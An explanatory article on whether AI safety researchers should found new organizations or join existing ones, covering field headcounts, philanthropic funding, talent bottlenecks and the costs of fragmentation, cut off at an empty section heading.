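# Whether to Found a New AI Safety Organization or Join an Existing One

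## What does a would-be founder choose between?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which range from misuse by criminals to systems that escape their developers' control. People do this work in nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI safety organization is one whose staff work mainly on these risks, through research, policy, auditing or training people. Most are only a few years old and employ a handful of people, and people in the field have debated since at least 2023 whether the field needs more of these organizations.

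Suppose a machine-learning researcher has an idea for a set of tests for whether AI agents hide their mistakes from the people who supervise them. She thinks the project would take four people two years. She also has an offer from the safety team of a large AI company, where she would work on something related instead. She has at least four options, although the choice is usually described as founding or joining. They differ in who employs her, who decides what she works on and who has to raise the money.

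### From a job to a new legal body

The simplest option is to take the post. An existing organization (any established employer for this kind of work, including the AI company) gives her a salary, colleagues, computing power and usually someone more experienced to learn from. She puts off her own project, perhaps for good, and works on the organization's agenda, meaning its research direction and its view of what the problem is and how to make progress.

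She could instead ask to start a team inside the company, either as a condition of taking the job or after proving herself for a year. The employer then covers overhead such as management, hiring, accounts, legal work and fundraising, but she needs its consent at the start and again at every budget. The project can later become independent if the employer agrees to the terms. Ought, a nonprofit that researched AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), spun off its research assistant Elicit as a separate company in September 2023. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) reports that Ought sold the company its intellectual property, which donors had funded, and transferred most of its staff. Austin Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund and is a friend of Elicit's founders, estimated in a reply that Ought had spent about $10 million over its life and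 had got about $8 million back by selling its Elicit shares.

Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity extends its legal status and administrative services to a project, usually for a fee. The researcher raises the money and chooses the work, while the charity receives the grants, employs the staff and does the accounting. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) named Rethink Priorities and Effective Ventures as charities that offered this at the time. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative provides a similar but narrower service, managing research expenses for 26 research groups.

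Or she could incorporate by registering a nonprofit or a company. The company is sometimes a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. No employer can then cancel or redirect the project, though a board and the funders still can. She also takes on all the overhead, and in a team of four, one full-time administrator is a quarter of the staff. A company can also raise money from investors, but Hobbhahn pointed out that they eventually want a product.

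A would-be founder does not have to decide all this at once. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people work together for six months on independent funding, and make the arrangement permanent only if they get along and find a good agenda.

### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) contains the most detailed public count. McAleese listed every technical AI safety organization he could find and estimated the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs). His corrected figures from September 2025 are 67 active organizations and 604 FTEs, an average of nine per organization. An earlier version counted one organization twice, and its totals of 68 and 620 still circulate. A second list covers 49 policy, governance and advocacy organizations, with about 500 FTEs. The two lists total roughly 1,100 FTEs, compared with 400 in his 2022 estimate, though part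 of the increase comes from listing more organizations.

The typical organization is smaller than the mean. McAleese's technical table has 66 active entries, which sum to the same 604 people, and the median entry has five. Thirty-eight entries have five people or fewer, and together they account for about a fifth of the staff. The eleven largest account for half, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, with 31. Forty-three of the 66 started in 2022 or later. The fifteen that started in 2024 may be the most relevant to a would-be founder, and their median size by the next year was three people.

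About fifteen of these are university groups, four are teams inside AI developers, and a couple are single researchers, so not all of them are organizations in the sense that matters to her. The table also doesn't give a failure rate. Only three entries have a year of closure, but McAleese would probably never have heard of a project that shut down quietly after eight months.

McAleese fitted a growth rate of 24% a year to the number of technical organizations and 21% to their staff. He gave each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding. For example, he counted 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the same as in 2025. The 21% therefore reflects the arrival of new organizations but no growth inside old ones, so the gap between the two rates is not evidence that the field is splitting into smaller organizations. If organizations tend to grow after they start,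 the true rate for staff was higher.

The headcounts are also uncertain. McAleese estimated them by looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then making what he called an intuitive guess. Readers were surprised at how few people he listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. He counted only people at organizations he could identify as working on AI safety, which leaves out many academics who study the same problems under another label. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen with each revision and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. That seems plausible, although McAleese attributed part of the revision to his change of model.

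A newer count may replace this one. In spring 2026 MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, paid a contractor to map the whole field, including headcounts and spending, and planned to publish the results later that year. The contractor's account, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, explains why any such total is uncertain. One investor appeared in a senior role at four organizations, while contractors didn't appear at all. Some organizations spend only a tenth or a quarter of their effort on AI. Many websites were for organizations that someone had started enthusiastically and then abandoned, so the number of organizations depends heavily on how much activity a counter requires.

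### Who pays

Most AI safety work outside companies, universities and governments depends on philanthropy, and one funder supplies more than half of the money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, gives these figures for AI safety grants.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
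| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish foundation with a pooled fund | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's fund, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant round of several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
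| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | ~$15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | ~$10M |
| Manifund | Open platform for public proposals | $6M | $8M |
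| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but both totals are uncertain. Some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate that starts from $130 million of grants the foundation said in June it was finalizing. It had not published a list of those grants by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

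Even the largest figure depends on which grants are counted. Manifund got $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but in August alone the organization committed $352 million.

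The money expected for 2026 comes to roughly $1.7 million for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's two lists. That ratio overstates how much is available per person, since some grants run for several years or pay for computing, and many of those 1,100 work for companies or governments. Much of the money also goes to a few large grants. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where McAleese had counted ten people.

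AI safety could receive more funding after Anthropic's stock market debut in November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the debut price. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety rather than global health or animal welfare, and many employees who also plan to give cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring.

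The researcher with the four-person project would need between $0.8 million and $2.4 million for two years, based on Hobbhahn's 2023 estimate that a junior research group costs $100,000 to $300,000 per person per year, everything included. BlueDot's Seed Grants, which range from $20,000 to $200,000 and take about four weeks to decide, would cover the full team for a few months. Halcyon Futures, which incubates new organizations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's program for founders, has funding bands that start at $200,000 to $2 million and go up to $200 million or more. Funders therefore offer grants of the size she needs, but she may not get one, since Coefficient expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

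### How the debate ran

When Hobbhahn called for more organizations in 2023, he was far less sure about funding. He guessed that the main funders together gave in the high tens of millions of dollars a year. He argued for new organizations because he thought existing ones were not growing fast enough to employ everyone able to contribute. He had just started one himself, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and he told readers that his piece was "certainly biased".

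Ozzie Gooen has argued against a field of many small organizations. Ryan Kidd defended the people who start them in a November 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd works at MATS, which has an interest in where its graduates can go next.

By then funders had begun to look for founders themselves. In this approach, called active grantmaking, a funder decides that a project is missing and recruits someone to found it instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient's chief executive wrote in the March letter that many of its best grants came about this way. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving made its search public with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that comes with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient plans to spend a billion dollars a year and needs organizations able to spend it well, so it too has a stake in whether people found new organizations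 or join existing ones.

People in this debate often conflate two questions. The first is whether the field would make more progress with many organizations or with fewer, larger ones. The second is where a particular person would do the most good, given the employers, funders and gaps that exist today. Hobbhahn based his answer to the second on his answer to the first. He granted that under most normal circumstances a person does better to join an existing organization, find a mentor and help it grow. But he thought AI safety was far from normal because it had so much unused talent and the problem was so urgent, and he told readers who understood the field and had an entrepreneurial mindset that it needed them. Project Tailwind's appeal makes the same inference: "An ecosystem needs institutions, and institutions need founders." That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the researcher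 with the job offer should become a founder.

Whether the field needs more organizations doesn't settle whether a particular person should found one. If the field needs twenty more, a would-be founder may still be a poor manager, or another group may be three months from starting the same project. She may also be right to start one when the field already has too many small organizations, if her project matters and no employer will take it.

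A would-be founder's decision depends on her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. If she takes a job, her impact depends on her replaceability, or how far someone else would do the work if she turned the job down. If she starts a project, it depends partly on the problem's neglectedness, or how little work it receives relative to its importance, and on whether anyone else would have taken up the project. The value of both options also depends on timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI systems transform the economy or pose extreme risks, because a new organization may need a year or more before it produces anything.

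## Can existing organizations take in the people who want to work on AI safety?

Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* during a hiring round at Apollo Research, and he thought its applicants alone could staff "a handful of new orgs". Drawing on that experience, he argued that employers turn away many people who could do useful work, and that existing organizations grow too slowly to hire them. He thought new organizations could take them in, and that the ones that failed would do the field little harm. He therefore wanted funders, founders and researchers to start more of them.

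### Who gets turned away, and what failure costs

Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 capable people for every position. The low figure counts people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting. The high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He had no formal method and drew on Apollo's applications, rejections he had seen at MATS, Anthropic, DeepMind and elsewhere, and conversations with people who were hiring. Such impressions can overstate the surplus, because someone who applies to six employers may be counted six times. Most of the people in the high figure would also need a mentor, so organizations could use that many only if somebody had time to train them.

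Rejected applicants can do independent research on a grant, but Hobbhahn thought few people with families or established careers would accept the insecurity. He therefore thought little would be lost even if more than half of new organizations failed, because many of their employees would otherwise have done no safety work or would have joined teams that make AI more capable. When an organization closed, its employees could take their new skills to another one.

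That seems right for a junior employee with no other offer, but much less so for the founder. If the researcher with the four-person project turns down the AI company and her organization fails after two years, the field loses the work she would have done on the company's safety team. Funders face problems too. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical safety grants, replied to Hobbhahn that seed funding for new organizations often led to complications, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change.

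### How fast would the field have to grow?

Hobbhahn compared aligning AI with the Manhattan Project, which involved 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, which involved 400,000. He estimated that 100 to 500 people were working full time on alignment in 2023, so matching those projects would take roughly thousandfold growth. Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was then 2040, about 15 years away, which would mean growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier and wanted much of the growth to come early, so he aimed for tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could manage tenfold growth in four years, but that doing it in two would probably take more organizations.

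A field that grows by a factor of *g* each year takes ln 10 / ln *g* years to grow tenfold. The gap between Hobbhahn's target and the measured rates is very large.

| Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 216% (×3.16) | 2 | Hobbhahn's target |
| 78% (×1.78) | 4 | What he thought existing organizations could manage |
| 58% (×1.58) | 5 | Thousandfold growth in 15 years |
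| 25% (×1.25) | 10.3 | Kidd's figure for deployed researchers |
| 21% (×1.21) | 12.1 | McAleese's fit to technical staff |

Tenfold growth from 2023 would have produced 1,000 to 5,000 technical staff by 2025, but McAleese counted about 600. The target is rough, though, and Hobbhahn called this part of his argument fairly speculative. Most people on the Manhattan Project built and operated plants, so the project's size is little evidence of how many researchers alignment needs.

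The 25% comes from Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The number of deployed researchers was growing at that annual rate, while applications from people who want to mentor at MATS were growing 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows even faster. Kidd wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow sixfold. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and growing a hundredfold would take 78%, the pace Hobbhahn thought existing organizations could manage.

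Kidd warned that the post contained "a lot of hot takes", and he didn't explain how he counted deployed researchers. MATS mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood, who supervise fellows alongside their jobs. More mentor applications mean that more employed people are willing to supervise someone for a few months, not that more senior people are without posts.

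### Do large organizations add more posts than small ones?

Even if the field needs many more jobs, existing organizations might be the best place to create them. One reader objected to Hobbhahn that companies usually grow in proportion to their size, so the large ones add the most jobs. Economists call this proportional growth Gibrat's law, after Robert Gibrat, who proposed it in 1931.

Suppose every organization grows 30% a year. A 100-person organization adds 30 posts, while ten five-person organizations add 15 between them because they employ only 50 people in total. Under Gibrat's law, the number of new posts depends only on the field's total headcount, however many organizations it has.

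A new organization still adds its starting team. Four people growing at 30% a year become about nine after three years. If a large employer had instead created four extra posts for the same people and grown at the same rate, those posts would also have become about nine. The gain from founding therefore depends on whether the employer would have created those posts. Hobbhahn argued that, at the pace organizations were hiring, a capable manager could build a team faster by founding an organization than by joining one. Someone whose agenda differed from her employer's might not get a team there.

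Research on firms gives the law partial support. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik's *Gibrat's Law* reviews about 60 papers and concludes that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically rejected. It holds best among the largest firms and in some service industries. Elsewhere, small firms that survive often grow faster than large ones, but small firms are also more likely to close. In one cited study of 1,971 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 1995, these two effects cancelled out, so expected growth did not differ significantly by size.

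A firm's age may matter more to its growth than its size. *Who Creates Jobs?*, by Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, used US census data and found no systematic relationship between size and growth after controlling for age. Young firms created more jobs whether they were small or large. This supports Hobbhahn's argument more than the simple arithmetic does, because a field that stops founding organizations will eventually have no young ones. But young firms also fail more often. In a US manufacturing sample that Santarelli and colleagues describe, about 33% of young firms closed within four years, compared with 15% of old ones.

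These studies cover commercial firms, which grow by selling more. An AI safety nonprofit usually grows when a funder approves a larger budget, and Kidd complained that grantmakers had limited the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. That constraint has loosened for at least one of them, Redwood Research. Its two-year grant of more than $70 million would pay for more than 100 people at $300,000 a year each, the top of Hobbhahn's range for junior groups. Senior staff and computing cost more, so Redwood will probably hire far fewer. Redwood also tried to grow quickly before 2023 and then shrank, so managing a large staff may be harder for it than funding one.

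### Why don't existing organizations just hire more?

Wache, a member of another small research group who commented on Hobbhahn's post, had once thought new organizations were pointless, since existing ones already had managers and operations staff. She changed her mind after talking to people at a few of them. She concluded that growth saves less overhead than one would expect, and that large organizations are harder to manage because they take more effort to coordinate and are slow to change direction. Their projects also share a reputation, so a mistake by one team can damage the others. She pointed out that ordinary companies face similar problems, which is why they tend to want longer hours from their staff instead of hiring more people part time.

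In interviews for MATS in late 2025, John Teichman spoke with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that many technical organizations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers. Even when there is money to hire more juniors, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before the quality of supervision falls. Employers therefore look for people who can work almost alone from the start and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust.

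Internal rules on headcount stopped some of the larger organizations from growing even when they clearly had the capacity. Hobbhahn's argument is strongest in these cases, because a new organization could use supervision that an employer's budget rules leave idle. Teichman did not say how many organizations this affected.

Employers' caution about hiring also keeps posts empty. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) describes 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organization received 670 applications for a special-projects post. Another routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts across the field stayed open for months, and some employers openly said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small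 team.

Most of those accounts came from people who had struggled to get hired, and employers had complaints too. One recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their résumés. Another organization found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. The 670 applications are therefore very weak evidence of how many people could have done the job.

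### Could large employers take most of the talent?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, made the opposite case in a reply to Kidd. He thought growing the field was a poor reason to found an organization. He argued that someone who only wants growth should instead work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR, a research nonprofit, because "they can consume tons of talent" and a newcomer could help them find more. But he also thought growing many of those organizations would have quite bad consequences, and he wanted more people with good strategic judgment to found new ones.

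Kidd answered that a great founder would do at least as much to scale the field by starting a research organization or training program as by working for one of those employers. He gave little argument for this beyond a list of organizations he considered successful, including Redwood, METR and Apollo. The list shows that founding sometimes works, but it leaves out the organizations that failed and what the same founders would have achieved as employees.

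Job advertisements give Habryka some support. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) analyzed three years of AI safety and security listings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Anthropic posted 253 and the UK's AI Security Institute posted 215, together slightly more than the 440 from all 53 nongovernmental organizations Żurek identified.

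However, many of the company jobs would not suit a rejected safety researcher. Nearly half of the 645 listings from AI companies asked for information security skills, and only 37% asked for research skills. A company's overall growth also doesn't mean its safety team is growing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in go-to-market roles, which involve selling AI products.

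The number of openings in 2026 varied widely, even among the better-known safety organizations. *Coverage roster* (2026), from the website AIS Hiring Snapshot, gives the number of public listings at each of eight organizations on June 17. Comparing these numbers with McAleese's technical headcounts from the previous September is crude, since a listing may be for replacing someone who left or for hiring several people.

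| Organization | Technical staff, September 2025 | Open posts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 6 |
| METR | 31 | 3 |
| Goodfire | 29 | 24 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | 12 |

The two largest organizations together had 81 staff and nine openings. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and Apollo Research together had 48 staff and 36 openings. Apollo also said it was still expanding across all its teams. So some existing organizations are trying to grow very quickly, though not the largest ones. Goodfire and Apollo are both young, which fits the research on firm age, but four organizations are far too few to test it.

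### Would the extra people be good enough?

Habryka and Kidd also disagreed about whether growth lowers quality. Kidd reported that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings of the fellows and scores on a coding test had risen. Habryka replied that the median fellow had become worse. He thought many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect.

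Habryka didn't accept the falling acceptance rate as evidence of quality. When a field offers prestige and well-paid careers, it attracts more people who learn to look suitable, so a program can reject a larger share of applicants while choosing worse people. He also suspected that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted ordinary machine-learning skill. Kidd agreed that MATS had moved from theory toward experiments, and approved of fellows spending more time on experiments than on strategy papers. The two were partly judging different qualities, and neither published data that would resolve their disagreement.

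The disagreement affects how large Hobbhahn's surplus is. If a useful researcher is someone who can run experiments on an agreed plan, the surplus is probably large. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that IT consultancies employ about 1,100 people with strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80% interval of roughly 250 to 3,200. Eight companies attempted a three-day trial project, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work. But even highly competent firms preferred to have an outside senior researcher set the direction. If a useful researcher must choose a worthwhile problem without help, far fewer of the rejected applicants would qualify.

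### Many fellows, few people to supervise them

The supply of junior people has grown greatly since 2023. AI safety research fellowships, which usually last a few months, were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. MATS (2026) moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for future founders and field-builders. OpenAI started a pilot safety fellowship in September. These programs remain hard to get into. Pivotal, which runs one of them, says programs like its own accept 1 to 5% of applicants.

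A field of 1,100 people that grows 25% a year adds about 275 posts a year. Even if it doubled in a year, it would add only 1,100, and fellows would outnumber new posts by about two to one. The actual excess is smaller, because some fellows attend more than one program, return to university or fill posts that others leave. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That is much better than in 2023, when Hobbhahn hoped to see half of them hired straight after the program and thought the field wasn't close. But MATS is among the most prestigious programs, and those fellows entered a smaller market.

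Senior researchers, research managers and heads of operations are much scarcer. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organizations with fewer than 50 staff mostly wanted people who could own and lead work independently. BlueDot trains people for such jobs, so it has an interest in the result, but Teichman heard much the same for MATS. Żurek found 349 leadership posts among her listings. Employers asked for management skills in just over half of these, operations skills in about a third, and research skills in only 9%. They fill many senior posts without advertising them, so the true demand is probably higher.

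This shortage is a reason for the researcher to found an organization if she could supervise more junior people there than at the AI company. If she can supervise three and the company would hire her but give her no team, founding would create three posts that fellows could fill and that would not otherwise exist. If the company would let her hire the same three people, founding would add no junior posts, and she would have to run the organization as well.

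Suppose she also recruits an experienced research manager who was supervising four people elsewhere. Her organization gains three junior posts, but his old employer loses supervision for four people until it replaces him. Recruiting a head of operations from another organization raises the same problem, because a good one can free an organization to hire several researchers. By 2023 Hobbhahn saw many good candidates for operations jobs and had stopped worrying about filling them, but by 2026 senior operations staff were among the hardest people to hire.

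Hobbhahn replied to the mentoring objection that senior people don't appear from nowhere. He argued that many capable mentors sit in company jobs that involve little mentoring, and that some fairly junior people would supervise well if they had the chance. New organizations would give both groups that chance. This is plausible over several years, but each organization that succeeds will need an experienced manager sooner than that. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 MATS report based on 31 interviews, found that teams of fewer than ten mainly wanted people to run experiments, while organizations with 10 to 30 staff prioritized strong communicators and managers.

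### Will AI systems replace the junior posts?

Hobbhahn assumes that the field can use many more junior researchers. The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS expected to need fewer within two to five years, at least for carrying out technical work that others had planned. Senior engineers also got more from AI tools than junior ones, because they could recognize and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers more often accepted it, and somebody then had to rewrite it.

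That forecast dates from late 2025, and it may come true early. In mid-2025, Schons and colleagues gave their three-day trial to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Every agent scored between 30% and 40%, while the three best consultancies scored above 90%. AI models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about what a junior researcher adds today.

Job listings are consistent with a fall in demand for juniors but don't establish one. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found that only 6% of the 69 open posts were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) described a job board dominated by posts for people with one to nine years of experience. The two are hard to compare because the snapshot counted a post as early-career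 if its title indicated this or it asked for at most two years of experience, while 80,000 Hours grouped everyone with one to four years as junior. A shortage of supervisors would also produce few entry-level openings, even if AI had no effect.

If employers are passing over good candidates only because they lack supervisors, a new organization that can train people will find those candidates available. If the cause is that AI systems now do the work those candidates would have done, a founder has less reason to hire them, or to start an organization to create junior posts.

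## What does it cost to spread the field over many small organizations?

Splitting a field among many small employers has drawbacks, even if new organizations create jobs that would not otherwise exist. Ozzie Gooen described these drawbacks in a 2023 piece about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's staff and money. He thought it was unusual that a few funders with similar views paid for most of the movement's work but spread the money over many small organizations. He ran one of them himself, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds software for forecasting and estimation and had two people at the time. He warned that he had written the piece quickly and that readers should take it with "a big grain of salt".

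### What small employers find hard

Gooen's first complaint was that nobody can move staff to urgent work. In a large company, an executive can take people off other teams. Amazon built the first version of Prime in less than two months, which Gooen attributed largely to Jeff Bezos's ability to reassign the right people quickly. Ten small nonprofits have no executive with authority over all of them. Each director has promised specific work to funders, so anyone who needs help has to persuade people one at a time.

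Employees have trouble changing roles too. Someone at a large company who doesn't get along with her manager, or wants to learn a new skill, can ask for a transfer. At a five-person nonprofit she usually has to resign and apply elsewhere, which Gooen thought could take two to six months or more. He had learned a lot in larger engineering teams and found running QURI isolating.

Every nonprofit also needs a board, which is legally in charge of it. Board members are usually unpaid and treat the role as a side project. Nobody supervises them, and the staff often choose them. In a large organization, trained, full-time managers who have bosses themselves do most of this oversight. Gooen thought effective altruists who disliked middle management had only shifted its work to boards and funders.

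Founders also have to handle accounting, employment law and security, often with no experience in them. Gooen spent months on tasks such as choosing accountants and setting up payments. Fiscal sponsorship later helped QURI, but he pointed out that a sponsor provides only part of what a larger employer does. Charities in general seem to neglect this work. Bridgespan Group (2009) describes a US study of more than 220,000 tax forms and 1,500 surveys, which found nonprofits with broken computers and staff who lacked the training they needed. Bridgespan blames reluctance to spend money on overhead, and a merger wouldn't necessarily change that.

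Weak projects can also take a long time to end. A large organization can close one and give the good people other work. A small nonprofit with a single mission would have to lay everyone off, so its leaders have a strong motive to convince themselves that the mission still matters. Funders rarely tell them to stop, and more often suggest another funder. Gooen estimates that one application round takes two to six months, and a team may go through two or three before it cuts staff. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine-learning professionals to work on AI safety, went through the slow process Gooen described, applying to all the major funders of such work over a year before closing for lack of money. It may not have been a weak project, though, since 78% of the 311 professionals it had called said the first call sped up their involvement.

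A reader who managed a small organization in Australia added that employers living from grant to grant can't offer proper parental leave, stable jobs or promotion, which puts off people who can't take the risk. When one person in a team of eight goes on leave, there may be nobody to take over the work. The same manager thought that fragmentation reduced the movement's influence on policy. Another reader contrasted the movement with Save the Children, which can easily get meetings with ministers because it maintains a single global brand.

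Several of these problems come partly from how funders give money. A funder could give a small organization three years of support, and a large organization's funding can be just as insecure as a small one's. The head of Rethink Priorities, a large research charity by the movement's standards, described how hard it is to plan when a funder gives $1 million one year and may not do so again. A small organization can be the safer employer for a while. If it has a grant for this year and six months of reserves, its two employees know roughly how long their jobs will last. In a larger organization, they could lose their jobs as soon as its leaders changed their minds about the project.

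### Does one large organization need less overhead?

Suppose 80 people work in ten organizations of eight. Each organization has a director, who supervises the researchers, and half an operations post, so 15 of the 80 people are overhead and 65 do research. If all 80 worked in one organization with a director, four operations staff and nine team managers, 14 would be overhead and 66 would do research, one more than before.

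The saving is small because the large organization needs a director above its team managers, which offsets the one operations post it saves. The one extra researcher comes entirely from having each manager supervise 7.3 people, compared with 6.5 for each director of a small organization.

The director and four operations staff leave 75 posts for managers and researchers. If each manager supervises *s* researchers, the organization needs 75/(1 + *s*) managers, and total overhead is 5 + 75/(1 + *s*) posts.

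| Researchers per manager | Managers | Overhead posts, out of 80 | Compared with ten small organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 more |
| 6.5 | 10 | 15 | the same |
| 7.3 | 9 | 14 | 1 fewer |
| 10 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 3.2 fewer |

Junior researchers need close supervision, so five per manager may be more realistic than ten, and at five the merger increases overhead. But the example leaves out some disadvantages of staying small. If each board has five members, ten organizations need 50 volunteers. If each of the ten directors spends a day a week raising money, their combined time equals two full-time posts, and a single director could probably raise the same total in less time.

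### The value of being able to move people

Saving one post in 80 matters much less than whether the other people are doing useful work. Suppose one of the ten small organizations is working on something that is no longer worthwhile. Its eight people use up a person-year every month and a half. If merging ended one such project a month and a half sooner each year, it would gain as much as the saved post. On Gooen's figures, two or three rounds of applications could delay the project's end by four to 18 months.

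But a large organization can only move people if its funders let it. One reader imagined 20 tiny organizations that merge while funders still tie 75% of the money to the original projects. The other 25% has to cover shared costs. In the 80-person example, that quarter would pay for 20 people, but 14 of them would be overhead, so the director could freely move only six. Most of the flexibility therefore depends on donors trusting the merged organization's leaders enough to stop choosing projects themselves.

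Those leaders can also use their authority badly. OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024. The Next Web reports that the company also disbanded the successor team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. The head of Rethink Priorities favored larger organizations, but he guessed that many of them also keep ineffective work going out of inertia or internal politics, and he said his own was not immune.

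Mergers can also make it harder for funders to show which work they value. Suppose two organizations have one project each. A grant to the first shows that the funder prefers its project. If each has two projects, a general grant to the first organization rules out only 4 of the 24 possible rankings of the projects, the ones that put both of the second organization's projects on top. A reader used this argument to defend small organizations, which a funder can reward or punish for exactly what they do. The argument is weaker for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving, which can tell a grantee which projects it likes.

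### Are larger organizations better managed?

There is good evidence that management affects productivity, although it comes from much larger employers. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed around 10,000 organizations in 20 countries by telephone. Interviewers scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, including how well a firm tracked its performance, set targets and dealt with poor performers. Managers didn't know they were being scored, and interviewers didn't know the firm's results. Firms whose management score was one standard deviation higher had about 45% higher sales per employee. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2016) covered over 11,000 firms in 34 countries and found that the same difference in score was associated with 37% higher labor productivity, or about 16% after controlling for capital and other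 firm characteristics.

Successful firms may simply be able to afford better managers, so a randomized trial is more informative. *Does management matter?* (Bloom, 2011) describes one with 20 Indian textile firms of about 300 employees, which included four months of free management consulting. According to the full paper of the same title, the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year compared with control plants. If better management raised the output of the 80 people in the example by even 10%, the gain would equal eight posts, far more than any plausible saving on overhead.

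It is much less clear that a merger would produce this improvement. The surveys covered firms with at least 100 employees, so the 80-person organization would be too small, and most AI safety organizations are much smaller. In the 2016 data, firms were about 49% larger for each standard deviation increase in management quality, but in the accompanying model this is partly because well-managed firms grow more. Putting ten badly managed groups under one director would not give them the management practices of a firm that grew because it was well run. The 2012 paper also leaves open whether these practices help or harm innovation, since close monitoring could discourage the free exploration that research needs.

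In these surveys, firms that their founders still owned and ran had the lowest average score of any ownership type. Bloom and his co-authors suggested that starting a firm and running a mature one take different skills. That is a reason to worry about a founder who stays in charge as her organization grows, but it doesn't show that she would manage four people badly.

### Do large firms get more out of talented people?

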